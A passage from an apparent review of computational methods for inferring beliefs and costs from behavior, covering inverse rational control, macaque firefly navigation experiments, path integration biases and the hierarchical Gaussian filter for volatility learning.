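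$$\sum_{s_{0:T}} P(g)\,P(s_0)\,P(b_0 \mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_{t-1},g)\,P(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_t)\,P(b_t \mid s_t).$$

The observer starts with prior probabilities for goals, states and beliefs, and favors combinations that make the actions likely.

For example, a student walks past a food truck and continues around a corner, where another truck might be parked. Suppose an observer gives even odds to which truck the student prefers and, independently, to whether the student expects to find the second one. The student walks on with probability 90% if they prefer the second truck and expect to find it, and 10% otherwise. After seeing the student walk on, the observer gives this combination a probability of 75%. If the observer had initially thought that only one student in ten would expect the second truck, the same walk would give a probability of 32%, so the conclusion depends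 on the observer's prior as well as the student's behavior.

Baker and colleagues used a food-truck scenario of this kind. People watched animations and judged which truck the character preferred and what it had expected to find out of sight. The researchers compared these judgments with their model's inferences. Agreement supports the model as an account of how people interpret others, but it does not show that their interpretations are correct, since an animated character has no beliefs to check them against.

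*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* simplifies the inference by assuming the agent knows the true state. The observer then has to infer only the goal and the state, and can learn about parts of the world it can't see by watching an agent who can. But this assumption rules out false beliefs.

### Describing behavior without a model of the world

All the methods above need some description of the task. Nicoletti and Celani avoid this by fitting a finite-state controller, an agent with a small number $M$ of internal states. The probability $\pi(a_t \mid m_t)$ gives its action in internal state $m_t$, and $g(m_{t+1} \mid m_t,a_t,y_t)$ gives its next internal state after action $a_t$ and observation $y_t$. If $\rho(m_0)$ is the probability of each starting state, the likelihood of the actions given the observations is

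$$P(a_{0:T} \mid y_{0:T}) = \sum_{m_{0:T+1}} \rho(m_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi(a_t \mid m_t)\,g(m_{t+1} \mid m_t,a_t,y_t).$$

The formula takes the observations as given, so the researcher does not need to know how the environment produced them. It also does not assume that the agent is rational. A wrong model of the task therefore cannot lead the researcher to infer false beliefs or strange rewards.

In one test, a simulated agent received a digit after each action and added it to a running total. It then chose action A if the total was even and B if it was odd. From 50 sequences of 100 steps, the method found a controller with three internal states that reproduced this behavior perfectly. One state handled the random first action, and the other two recorded whether the total was even or odd.

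The fitted controller was simpler than the agent, which kept track of the whole total. The method found what the agent needed to remember to behave as it did, rather than what it remembered. With real animals, too, the internal states describe behavior compactly and may not correspond to distinct brain states.

Nicoletti and Celani fitted controllers to the behavior of rats accumulating evidence and mice facing changing conditions. A few internal states were enough to reproduce the behavior accurately, and some of the fitted controllers matched known decision mechanisms, such as an accumulator that gradually forgets old evidence. The approach becomes harder with richer behavior, because the number of parameters grows roughly as $M^2$ times the number of possible actions times the number of possible observations, where $M$ is the number of internal states. With two actions and nine digits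 as observations, three internal states require about 160 parameters and ten require about 1,800.

This approach treats a reward as just another observation that may change the internal state, so it cannot determine whether an animal pressed a lever eagerly or reluctantly, or whether the animal did the best it could with what it knew. The internal state is a belief about the world only if the researcher adds a model of how the world produces observations. The controller can predict what the animal will do after familiar observations, but it gives no principled way to predict how behavior would change if food became more valuable or actions took more effort.

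*Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* also argues for flexible models, on the grounds that simple models based on Bayesian inference or reinforcement learning often mischaracterize behavior because of researchers' assumptions. Flexible models can also help test IRC. If a small controller predicts an animal's choices much better than any agent in the rational family, that family probably leaves out something important. When both predict equally well, comparing them does not reveal which of the possible beliefs and rewards is right.

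The following table compares the methods.

| Method | What the researcher observes | What the method assumes | What it infers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herman and colleagues | States and actions | In the experiments, that the agent knows the true dynamics | Rewards and dynamics | Simulated agents |
| Reddy and colleagues | States and actions | Rewards in the training tasks, and the real dynamics | Assumed dynamics, then rewards in new tasks | Simulated agents; 12 people for the dynamics |
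| Wei and colleagues | States and actions | How accurate the agent's model is likely to be | Rewards and assumed dynamics | Simulated agents and robots |
| Schultheis and colleagues | Movements, possibly incomplete | Linear dynamics and known noise | Costs and moment-to-moment beliefs | Simulated agents; a macaque |
| Straub and Rothkopf | Target and cursor positions | Linear dynamics and quadratic costs | Perceptual uncertainty, motor noise, effort cost and assumed target motion | Simulated agents; people tracking targets |
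| Straub and colleagues, nonlinear control | Movements, without the commands | The form of the dynamics, noise and costs | Costs, motor noise and perceptual uncertainty | Simulated agents |
| Straub and colleagues, neural networks | Continuous decisions | The form of the perceptual model and costs | Uncertainties, prior beliefs and costs | Simulated decisions |
| Baker and colleagues | A character's movements and surroundings | Sensible action, and priors over goals and beliefs | Desires and beliefs | People's judgments of animated characters |
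| Nicoletti and Celani | Actions and observations | A small number of internal states | Internal states, their updates and the policy | Simulated agents; rats and mice |

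## What macaques believe when they steer to a hidden target

The firefly task that Kwon and colleagues gave to simulated agents was first used in experiments with macaques and people. When a monkey stops in the wrong place, it may have misjudged its own movement, or it may have decided that a better approach was not worth the effort. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by changing the task, tracking the animals' eyes and, in one case, fitting IRC to the monkeys' movements.

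### Catching fireflies

Lakshminarasimhan, Avila and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the Mind’s Eye*, trained three macaques to steer across a virtual plain. On each trial, a disc called the firefly appears on the ground for 300 milliseconds and then vanishes. It lies 0.7 to 4 meters away, up to 40 degrees to either side. The monkey uses a joystick to control its forward speed, up to 2 meters per second, and its turning speed, up to 90 degrees per second. It gets a drop of juice only if it stops within 0.6 meters of the disc's center. The researchers chose the 0.6-meter limit so that the monkeys would succeed on about two-thirds of trials.

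The ground texture is made of small triangles that each jump to a random place after about a quarter of a second. Their motion across the screen, called optic flow, shows the monkey how fast it is moving and turning, but the monkey has to track its position by adding up its movements (path integration). It can also predict its movements from the joystick, if it knows how the joystick works.

After long training, the monkeys showed little systematic error. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues fitted lines relating the distance and direction of the monkeys' stopping points to those of the targets, where a slope of 1 means no bias. The average slope was 0.92 for distance and 0.98 for direction, and the monkeys stopped a little short of distant targets. Untrained people who got no feedback went too far and turned too much, with slopes of 1.21 and 1.78. Feedback quickly brought the slopes down to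 0.95 and 1.15, and most of the improvement lasted after the feedback ended.

A monkey can perform well on average even if its internal model is wrong. For example, a monkey that underestimates its speed could learn from missed rewards to stop before it believes it has reached the target. Untrained people are therefore better subjects for studying how primates misjudge their own motion.

### Slow speeds or a leaky memory

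In *A Dynamic Bayesian Observer Model Reveals Origins of Bias*, Lakshminarasimhan (2018) compared two explanations for why people overshoot the target. They might underestimate their speed because they expect to be moving slowly. Or they might judge their speed correctly but gradually forget how far they have travelled, which is called leaky integration.

A simple version of the slow-speed account uses a Gaussian prior centered on zero, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. If optic flow gives a speed measurement $m$ with standard error $\sigma_m$, Bayes' rule gives the estimate

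$$\hat v = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_m^2}\,m.$$

When the prior is twice as wide as the measurement error, the factor in front of $m$ is 0.8. Someone moving at 1.5 meters per second then feels, on average, a speed of 1.2 meters per second. They must travel $4/0.8 = 5$ meters to cover what feels like 4 meters.

Under leaky integration, the felt distance $\hat x$ grows with the true speed $v$ but also decays:

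$$\frac{d\hat x}{dt} = v - \frac{\hat x}{\tau}, \qquad \hat x(t) = v\tau\,(1 - e^{-t/\tau}).$$

With a time constant $\tau$ of 5.4 seconds and a speed of 2 meters per second, this person also travels 5 meters to cover a felt 4. One target distance cannot separate the two accounts, but several can:

| Target distance | Distance traveled, slow-speed prior | Distance traveled, leaky integration |
|---|---|---|
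| 2 m | 2.5 m | 2.2 m |
| 4 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 8 m | 10.0 m | 14.6 m |

Moving more slowly gives the person with the leaky memory more time to forget, so at 1 meter per second they would travel 7.3 meters when aiming for a target 4 meters away. The simple slow-speed account still predicts 5 meters.

In the 2018 experiment, a slow-speed prior explained people's errors better than leaky integration did. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues later measured overshoot in people without feedback, and it was also proportional to target distance, as in the middle column. If a slow-speed prior was the only cause, the slope of 1.21 means that these people perceived their forward speed as about 83% of its true value.

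The 2018 model also predicted that, over long enough distances, the overshoot from the slow-speed prior can turn into an undershoot. The model assumes that people stop where they expect the greatest reward. Their uncertainty about their position grows as they travel, so stopping early can give them a better chance of being near the target. Suppose a person feels they have traveled 8.5 meters, with a standard deviation of 2.3 meters, and knows that the target is 10 meters from the start. Stopping now gives a 17% chance of being within 0.6 meters of it. If they continue until they feel they have traveled 10 meters, and the standard deviation grows to 3.5 meters, the chance falls to 14%. A further experiment confirmed that the bias reverses with distance, whereas a leak on its own predicts an overshoot that keeps growing.

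*Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* (Alefantis, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that people don't overshoot only because they see the target as farther away than it is. Eleven people steered to targets 3 meters away, a journey that typically took about two seconds, and the ground texture was visible for only the first 500, 750, 1,000 or 1,500 milliseconds. They overshot less when they saw the texture for longer, even though the targets were always equally far away. A slow-speed prior predicts this, because poorer measurements give the prior more weight. In the example above, doubling the measurement error would lower the factor from 0.8 to 0.5.

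### Noise in the estimate of movement

In *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans*, Stangl, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion about where most error originates. Their participants wore virtual reality headsets and held a baton while an experimenter led them along curved paths. At up to four points on each path, participants reported the distance and direction back to the start. The researchers fitted a model that allowed for a wrong speed estimate, a leak, a constant drift, noise that accumulates along the path, and noise in the reports.

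Accumulating noise was the largest source of error in both young and older adults, and it was greater in the older group. A model in which noise grew with distance fitted much better than one in which it grew with time. Their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, differed by 194 for the young adults and 525 for the older ones. A difference well above 10 counts as very strong evidence. Noise in memory should keep building up while a person stands still, so this suggests the noise enters through the estimate of movement.

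These findings conflict less with the slow-speed prior than they seem to. A prior shifts the average stopping point, while noise scatters individual stops around it. The 2018 model also needs growing uncertainty to explain the reversal. Stangl and colleagues' participants walked, so they could feel their bodies move. The researchers also used straight walks of 2, 6 and 10 meters to correct each person's reports of distance. They meant this to remove errors in putting a distance into words, but it could also have removed some of any tendency to underestimate every distance by the same proportion.

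Noise probably accounts for most of the trained monkeys' missed rewards, since they missed about a third of the time even though their average slopes were close to 1.

### Changing the controls and the scene

A monkey with an accurate internal model of the joystick could do fairly well without looking at the ground. Alefantis and colleagues tested whether monkeys rely on optic flow by changing the task in three ways. They describe the monkey's speed $s_t$ and what it sees, $o_t$, as

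$$s_t = G\,a_t + \eta_t, \qquad o_t = s_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the joystick position. The researchers changed the joystick gain $G$, pushed the monkey off course through $\eta_t$, and made the optic flow less informative, which increases the noise $\varepsilon_t$.

They tested joystick gains of 1, 1.5 and 2, in blocks of 500 trials. The slopes relating stopping distance to target distance show how far the monkeys adjusted:

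| Joystick gain | Monkeys' slope | Slope if they had not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.64 |

The monkeys scored 0.71 at a gain of 1.5 and 0.67 at a gain of 2, on a scale from 0 (no compensation) to 1 (perfect compensation). People scored 0.94 for distance, even though their gain switched unpredictably between 1 and 2 from trial to trial.

The Kalman filter from the firefly model gives one way to interpret the monkeys' partial adjustment. Suppose a monkey still assumes a gain of 1 and estimates its speed by giving a weight of $K$ to what it sees and $1-K$ to what it predicts from the joystick. When the real gain is 2, it moves at twice its usual speed but estimates only $1+K$ times that speed, so it travels $2/(1+K)$ times as far as before. The monkeys traveled $1.09/0.82 = 1.33$ times as far, which gives $K \approx 0.5$. The same calculation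 for a gain of 1.5 gives about 0.6. Given the uncertainty in the measurements, a single weight could roughly explain both results.

But a monkey that ignored the ground and had partly relearned the joystick would stop in the same place. If it assumed a gain of 1.5 when the real gain was 2, it would also travel $2/1.5 = 1.33$ times as far. The timing favors the visual explanation, because the monkeys' compensation for distance had already reached about 0.65 in the first 20 trials of a block and rose only slightly after that. Still, an experienced monkey may learn something about its joystick in 20 trials.

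The pushes give stronger evidence, because the monkeys could not have predicted them from what they knew about the joystick. On half the trials, the scene moved for one second as if something had shoved or turned the monkey. The strongest shove moved the monkey about 1 meter, enough to carry it out of the reward zone. The monkeys missed targets by an average of 0.71 meters on these trials and 0.55 meters on undisturbed ones. If they had ignored the pushes, they would have missed by 0.87 meters. They avoided about half of the extra error, and people avoided nearly all of theirs.

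The monkeys responded more strongly to backward shoves than to forward ones. They may have perceived the backward shoves better, but a forward shove also moves a monkey closer to its target without any effort, so it can stop sooner.

For the last change, Alefantis and colleagues reduced the density of triangles from 2.5 to 0.1 per square meter. The monkeys' average error rose from 0.65 to 0.80 meters. When the researchers removed the texture for human participants, their error rose from 1.68 to 2.50 meters. Both species therefore use optic flow but can still steer to some extent with little or none of it, presumably by predicting their movements from the joystick.

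The study also regressed log travel time on log distance and log speed. An ideal path integrator travels for a time equal to distance divided by speed, so log distance should have a weight of 1 and log speed a weight of −1. The monkeys' weights for log speed were between about −0.3 and −0.5 across all trials, but close to −1 in rewarded ones. This analysis adds less than it seems to, because the result for rewarded trials is almost automatic. A monkey earns a reward only by stopping near the target, so in those trials its speed multiplied by its travel time must roughly equal the target's distance, whatever strategy it used.

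### When the vehicle handles differently

Stavropoulos, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, changed how the virtual vehicle responded to people's joysticks. At one extreme, the joystick set the speed almost directly, as in ordinary driving. At the other, it mainly set the acceleration, so steering felt sluggish, as on ice. The speed at each time step followed a rule of the form

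$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\max}\,u_t, \qquad \alpha = e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

where $u_t$ is the joystick position, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and the time constant $\tau$ now measures how sluggish the vehicle is. The researchers let $\tau$ drift from trial to trial and gave no feedback on performance. Participants saw optic flow, felt the motion of a moving platform in darkness, or had both.

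People traveled farther toward the same target when $\tau$ was larger. The correlation between $\tau$ and distance error was 0.36 with optic flow and 0.52 with the moving platform alone. Stavropoulos and colleagues attribute this to an incorrect internal model. In their account, people misjudged the current value of $\tau$ and did not fully adapt when it changed.

Coasting shows how such a mistake could work. A vehicle moving at 1 meter per second travels another $\tau$ meters (with $\tau$ in seconds) after the driver lets go of the joystick. A driver who always assumes $\tau$ is 1.5 seconds expects to coast 1.5 meters. If $\tau$ is actually 0.6 seconds, the vehicle stops 0.9 meters short, and if it is 3 seconds, the vehicle goes 1.5 meters too far. Drivers can correct some of this error if they see or feel how fast they are moving, which fits the weaker effect with optic flow.

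Effort might also contribute. To stop a sluggish vehicle promptly, a person has to pull the joystick back to brake, and someone who disliked doing so would overshoot when $\tau$ was large. That dislike alone would not explain why people stopped short when $\tau$ was small.

The experiment also complicates the slow-speed account. With optic flow alone, participants stopped short on average (a slope of 0.88), whereas people without feedback in the earlier experiments went too far. If people do expect to move slowly, other features of the task, such as how the vehicle responds, can outweigh that expectation.

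### Following the target with the eyes

Stopping points give only one measurement per journey, so Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues looked for a continuous sign of belief in the monkeys' eye movements, which they did not train or reward. If a monkey keeps looking at the place where it believes the target is, its gaze should move toward the center and downward as the monkey approaches. The virtual viewpoint was 10 centimeters above the ground, so a target straight ahead is 1.4 degrees below the horizon at 4 meters and 11.3 degrees below it at half a meter.

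The monkeys' eyes roughly followed the target's position, although the target was no longer visible. The researchers calculated where the eyes would point if they followed the target's true position. This prediction explained about 53% of the variance in eye position just after the target vanished and 12% by the end of the journey. The researchers' measure, the square root of these proportions, fell from 0.73 to 0.35. Some decline is natural if the monkey becomes less certain of the target's position while steering.

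Optic flow can also move the eyes by reflex, so the researchers replayed recorded journeys to the monkeys without a joystick. Their eyes then followed the target's position much less closely, with an average score of 0.08 compared with 0.27 during active steering. The difference was small for one of the three monkeys, perhaps because that monkey was still doing the task mentally.

The evidence that gaze follows the believed position, and not just the true one, is weaker. The eyes followed the target more closely on rewarded trials, and larger stopping errors went with larger gaze errors, but the correlation between the errors was only 0.14, against 0.04 when the researchers shuffled trials with similar target distances. The correlation also used only the sizes of the errors, not their directions, so it might arise because an inattentive monkey steers badly and looks in the wrong place for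 unrelated reasons. A stricter test would check whether a monkey that stops to the left of a target had also been looking too far to the left.

Eye movements may also help to form the belief. When five people had to keep their eyes on a fixed cross while steering, the correlation between target distance and stopping distance fell from 0.71 to 0.49. Gaze is still a useful check on the beliefs that IRC infers from steering. If a monkey looks steadily to the left while the fitted model implies that it believes the target is on its right, the mismatch would need an explanation.

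### Fitting inverse rational control to monkeys

Chen reported the first IRC fit to monkeys in 2022 at COSYNE, a computational neuroscience conference. The model followed the approach of Kwon and colleagues. According to the abstract, the fitted model captured the monkeys' behavior. It also showed that the monkeys changed the weight they gave to their observations when the controls behaved unexpectedly, and that they valued targets straight ahead more than targets to the side.

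No full paper on this fit appears to have followed. The abstract contains no numbers, so it omits the number of monkeys and trials, the estimated parameters and their uncertainty. It also doesn't report whether the model predicted journeys left out of the fitting, or how it compared with simpler models. Chen and colleagues again described their 2024 study of autistic and neurotypical people as the first application of IRC to real data.

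The finding about observations is plausible, although the abstract does not give the direction of the change in their weight. A rational monkey whose joystick becomes unreliable should rely less on its predictions and more on what it sees. In the earlier Kalman filter example, vision had twice the error of the prediction and received a weight of 0.2. If the monkey decides its prediction is only as accurate as its vision, that weight rises to 0.5.

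The weight would also rise to 0.5 if the monkey came to think its vision was twice as sharp, because the weight depends only on the ratio of the two uncertainties. A change in weight therefore does not show which of the two beliefs changed. The variability of the monkey's movements could help tell them apart, but only if the fit estimated both kinds of noise well. Because agents of this kind never learn, a researcher would also have to estimate separate parameters for normal and altered controls. Those estimates could describe the change without explaining how the monkey discovered that something was wrong.

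### Does a monkey prefer targets straight ahead?

The juice reward was the same in every direction in the published versions of the task, so a monkey that favors central targets must have another reason. Turning might take effort, or the monkey might believe it is less likely to hit a target to the side. Both explanations can produce the same expected gain.

Suppose a juice reward is worth 1, steering costs 0.1, and a monkey expects to hit a central target 75% of the time but a side target only 60% of the time. Its expected gains are 0.65 for the central target and 0.50 for the side target. An observer who assumed a 75% chance for both would conclude that juice from side targets is worth only 0.8 to the monkey, since $0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.1 = 0.50$. An observer who made the same assumption but kept the value of juice at 1 would conclude that steering to the side costs 0.25.

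The monkey might even be right to expect more misses at the side. In Alefantis and colleagues' experiment with different joystick gains, the slope for direction at the normal gain was 0.73, so the monkeys stopped too close to straight ahead on average. For a target 4 meters away, that error alone would leave a monkey about 0.66 meters from the center if the target was 35 degrees to the side, just outside the reward zone, but only 0.19 meters away if it was at 10 degrees. But the slope for direction in Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' experiment was 0.98, and at that slope the misses would be hardly any larger for side targets than for central ones. The two studies fitted their lines differently, and neither reports how often the monkeys succeeded at each angle.

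IRC can in principle separate these explanations, because the same assumed noise that lowers a monkey's expected chance of success also affects how it steers throughout the journey. Whether it separated them here depends on the model's parameters. The later model for people had separate costs for moving forward and turning, but no separate reward for targets in different directions. If that model had been fitted to the same monkey, the fit could have explained the preference for central targets only by effort or by beliefs about turning.

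Giving an animal a choice of targets makes its preferences easier to see. In *Primate Gaze Behavior Reflects Dynamic Decision-Making in Naturalistic Navigation* (Choi, Alefantis and colleagues, 2024), 13 people and two monkeys could steer to either of two targets with equal rewards. They preferred the nearer target when the directions were the same and the more central one when the distances were the same. Choi and colleagues took this as a sign that primates consider the effort of reaching a target. But near and central targets may also be easier to hit, so a monkey that found steering effortless but doubted its aim could make the same choices.

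## Inferring what people believe about volatility and uncertainty

A monkey steering to a firefly has to plan, because each movement changes what it sees next. In many experiments with people, participants only predict the next outcome, and their predictions do not affect what happens. Researchers can then ignore planning and study how beliefs change. Much of this work concerns volatility, which is how quickly the hidden quantities behind the outcomes change. Someone who expects high volatility should rely more on recent outcomes, because older ones soon go out of date.

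### Observing the observer

In the paper that summarizes Wald's theorem, Daunizeau and colleagues also proposed a general method for inferring beliefs from behavior. They call it meta-Bayesian because the experimenter uses Bayes' rule to learn about a person who they assume also uses it.

The method explains behavior with two models. The perceptual model describes how the person thinks hidden states produce what they see or hear. Its parameters include the person's prior beliefs and the volatility they expect. Together with the stimuli, these parameters determine the person's belief on every trial. The response model turns that belief into a measurable response, such as a choice or a reaction time. Its parameters describe how much errors and delays matter to the person, and how random their responses are. Inverse rational control estimates both kinds of parameter, but it also has to work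 out how a rational agent would plan.

A simple example from the same paper shows how a second measurement can separate a belief from a cost. A person has to estimate an unknown average from noisy samples, each with a variance of 1. Their prior belief is centered on zero and has precision $\lambda$, where precision means one divided by the variance. After $n$ samples, the variance of their belief is $1/(\lambda+n)$. If the loss is the squared error plus a cost $c$ for each sample, the expected loss is

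$$\frac{1}{\lambda+n} + cn,$$

which is smallest when $n = 1/\sqrt{c} - \lambda$. Someone with $\lambda = 2$ and a cost of 0.01 takes eight samples. So does someone with a stronger prior, $\lambda = 4$, and a cost of about 0.007. The number of samples therefore can't tell us which person we are observing.

The two people's estimates can differ because the prior pulls each one toward zero by a different amount. If the eight samples average 10, the first person answers 8 and the second about 6.7. If the samples average 1, the answers are 0.8 and 0.67, and a little random error could hide the difference. Daunizeau and colleagues therefore suggest using strong signals in such an experiment. They also point out that researchers can check for such trade-offs before collecting data, by calculating how the errors in different parameters would be correlated.

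Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (II)*, applied the method to reaction times. Nineteen people heard one of two tones and then decided as quickly as possible whether a picture showed a face or a house. Each tone predicted the picture with a probability that changed between blocks of trials. The participants knew that this probability would change, but not when or by how much. People respond faster to a picture they expect, so their reaction times carry information about their beliefs even when all their answers are correct.

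The researchers compared two perceptual models. In the static model, the person assumes the link between tone and picture never changes, so each new trial affects their belief less than the last. In the dynamic model, the person assumes the link drifts, and gradually discounts old trials. The data clearly distinguished the two models for at least one tone in 13 people, and favored the dynamic model in 12 of them.

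Two participants had almost identical distributions of reaction times, but the order of their fast and slow responses led to different estimates of their beliefs. One seemed to expect a stable link and averaged over many trials, while the other seemed to expect frequent change. The researchers had to assume how precisely people perceived the pictures, because they could not reliably estimate it together with the other unknown parameters.

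### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

In the dynamic model, the person expects the same amount of drift on every trial. But people may believe that volatility itself changes, with calm and turbulent periods. Mathys and colleagues introduced the hierarchical Gaussian filter in 2011 to describe such beliefs. *Uncertainty in perception and the Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (Mathys, Lomakina and colleagues, 2014) extended it to any number of levels.

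The standard version for outcomes of two kinds has three levels. The lowest, $x_1$, is the outcome itself, such as a house (1) or a face (0). The second, $x_2$, is the current tendency toward outcome 1, expressed as log odds, so a tendency of 0 means a 50% chance. The third, $x_3$, controls the volatility of that tendency. On each trial, $x_2$ changes by a random amount with variance

$$e^{\kappa x_3 + \omega}.$$

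The parameter $\omega$ sets the constant part of the volatility, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly the volatility depends on $x_3$. The third level also drifts with constant variance $\vartheta$. These three parameters and the person's initial beliefs belong to the perceptual model.

Exact Bayesian updating would require difficult integrals, so Mathys and colleagues derived an approximation that treats the beliefs about $x_2$ and $x_3$ as Gaussian. Let $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ be the mean and variance of the person's belief about the tendency, $\mu_3$ their estimate of $x_3$, and $p$ the chance they give to outcome 1. After outcome $u$, the new variance and mean are

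$$\sigma_2' = \left[\frac{1}{\sigma_2 + e^{\kappa\mu_3+\omega}} + p(1-p)\right]^{-1}, \qquad \mu_2' = \mu_2 + \sigma_2'\,(u-p).$$

The difference $u-p$ is the prediction error. The more uncertain a person is, the more a given error changes their belief. Mathys and colleagues call the error weighted in this way a precision-weighted prediction error.

Suppose a person gives outcome 1 a 70% chance ($\mu_2 = 0.85$, with a variance of 0.5) and then sees outcome 0. Let $\kappa = 1$ and $\omega = -3$. If the person's estimate of $x_3$ is 0, the expected drift adds $e^{-3} = 0.05$ to the variance. The new variance is 0.49, and the tendency changes by $0.49 \times (-0.7) = -0.35$. The chance the person gives to outcome 1 falls to 62%. If the person instead thinks the world is much more volatile, with an estimate of 3 for $x_3$, the drift adds $e^0 = 1$ to the variance, and the same outcome lowers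 the chance to 51%.

The person then updates their estimate of volatility, using a second prediction error:

$$\delta_2 = \frac{\sigma_2' + (\mu_2'-\mu_2)^2}{\sigma_2 + e^{\kappa\mu_3+\omega}} - 1.$$

This is positive when the belief about the tendency has moved further than expected. For the first person it is 0.11, which raises their estimate of $x_3$. If they had seen outcome 1, it would have been −0.06 and lowered the estimate. Both changes are tiny. With a variance of 1 in the person's belief about $x_3$, the surprising outcome raises their estimate by only about 0.005. People therefore need many trials to learn about volatility, and studying how they learn it also takes many trials.

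### What choices reveal about the filter

A common response model gives the probability of choosing option 1 as

$$P(\text{choose } 1) = \frac{p^\zeta}{p^\zeta + (1-p)^\zeta}.$$

The parameter $\zeta$ acts as the inverse softmax temperature, so a higher value means less randomness in how beliefs become choices (decision noise). The log odds of the choice are $\zeta\mu_2$, so a person who gives option 1 a 73% chance and has $\zeta = 1$ chooses it as often as someone who gives it a 62% chance and has $\zeta = 2$. Researchers can distinguish these two people only by how their choices change over a series of outcomes.

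Other ambiguities remain however long the series is. If beliefs about volatility affect choices only by changing how fast the person learns, we can add 2 to every value of $x_3$ and subtract $2\kappa$ from $\omega$ without changing the predicted choices. The same is true if we double the scale of $x_3$ and halve $\kappa$. Mathys and colleagues therefore advise fixing two of three quantities: the person's initial estimate of $x_3$, $\kappa$ and $\omega$. A fitted value of $\kappa$ depends on this convention, so we cannot directly compare estimates from two studies that fix different values.

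Researchers can estimate all three quantities if beliefs about volatility also affect choices in another way. For example, people might choose more randomly when they think the world is volatile. Mathys and colleagues tested this on one person's 320 choices by setting $\zeta = e^{-\mu_3}$. The evidence favored this model by a factor of about 1,600 over one with constant decision noise, but by a factor of only about 2 over one in which decision noise depended on the person's uncertainty about the tendency. So this person's decision noise probably varied, but the data provide little evidence about which belief was responsible.

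*Anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex oscillations underlie learning alterations*, a 2023 study of anxiety, also fitted the filter with both constant and volatility-dependent decision noise.

Mathys and colleagues tested parameter recovery by simulating people who each made 320 choices. They varied $\kappa$ from 0.5 to 3.5 and $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 24, and compared four fitting methods. All four reliably distinguished different values of $\kappa$ when decision noise was low or moderate. When noise was high, three methods tended to underestimate $\kappa$, and the fourth tended to give estimates near the middle of the range. So with most of these methods, a person who chooses erratically can look like someone whose learning hardly depends on volatility.

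This test was easier than many real applications because the researchers used true parameter values that would be unknown in real data. They fixed $\omega$ at its true value. They estimated $\vartheta$, but centered its prior on 0.0025, the value every simulated person had, so good estimates of $\vartheta$ could have come from the prior alone.

The approximation can also fail when $\vartheta$ is too large, because an update can then give the belief about $x_3$ a negative precision, which is meaningless. Mathys and colleagues therefore recommend an upper limit on $\vartheta$. In *A simple model for learning in volatile environments*, Piray and Daw (2020) proposed the volatile Kalman filter as an alternative. It is less flexible but approximates exact inference more closely, and they report that it works better when fitted to data.

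More recent studies still use both the filter and simpler alternatives. *Bayesian Workflow for Generative Modeling in Computational Psychiatry* (2025) recommends a procedure for fitting such models and applies it to an enhanced three-level filter. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* (2026) instead uses a hidden Markov model, partly because its parameter estimates are more robust. In this model, the better option switches between two possibilities.

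### Stable and volatile periods

Many experiments measure the learning rate, which is the proportion of the prediction error that a person adds to their estimate. With a learning rate of 0.3, an outcome 10 points higher than predicted raises the next prediction by 3 points.

In 2007, Behrens and colleagues gave people a task with 120 trials in a stable period and 170 in a volatile one. According to *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025), the study gave the first evidence that people use higher learning rates when the chances of reward change often.

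The size of this effect may depend on how researchers calculate the learning rate. *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* (2025) averaged the trial-by-trial learning rates from three models of behavior in this design and found no difference between stable and volatile periods (p = 0.92). The study suggests that the unequal number of trials in the two periods may have contributed to this result.

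Browning and colleagues used a similar design in 2015 to study anxiety. The more anxious people were, the less their learning rates rose from the stable period to the volatile one. Researchers mostly took this as a sign that anxious people have trouble estimating volatility.

### Confusing volatility with noise

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, offered a different explanation. They argued that anxious people may misjudge outcome noise, the random variation in single outcomes, which they call stochasticity. Suppose a hidden quantity drifts with variance $v$ on each trial, and noise with variance $s$ affects each outcome. The best learning rate is the Kalman gain,

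$$\alpha = \frac{w+v}{w+v+s},$$

where $w$ is the variance of the learner's belief after the previous outcome. Higher volatility raises the learning rate and more noise lowers it.

After many trials, $w$ settles to a constant value and the learning rate depends only on the ratio of $v$ to $s$, just as the weight a monkey gives to vision depends only on a ratio. A person who assumes $v = 4$ and $s = 16$ therefore has the same learning rate, 0.39, as a person who assumes $v = 16$ and $s = 64$.

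A researcher who leaves out volatility or noise can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose someone correctly assumes that volatility is $v = 4$ and noise is $s = 64$, which gives a learning rate of 0.22. If the researcher's model fixes $s$ at 16, it can produce this learning rate only with $v = 1$. The researcher would conclude that the person greatly underestimates volatility, when the person has correctly accounted for the noise.

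Learners face a similar problem, because volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable. Piray and Daw explain that the order of the outcomes can help, because volatility makes successive outcomes more strongly correlated and noise makes them less so. For example, when $v = 100$ and $s = 16$, outcomes typically jump by about 11.5 points from one trial to the next, and the same is true when $v = 4$ and $s = 64$. In the second case, though, an upward jump is more likely to be followed by a downward one. The correlation between successive jumps is −0.48, compared with −0.12 in the first case.

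Piray and Daw simulated learners that could not estimate either noise or volatility, one lacking each ability. A noise-blind learner mistakes noise for volatility, so its learning rate rises when outcomes become noisier. A volatility-blind learner mistakes change for noise, so its learning rate falls when the world becomes more volatile. Both learners adjust their learning rates in the wrong direction.

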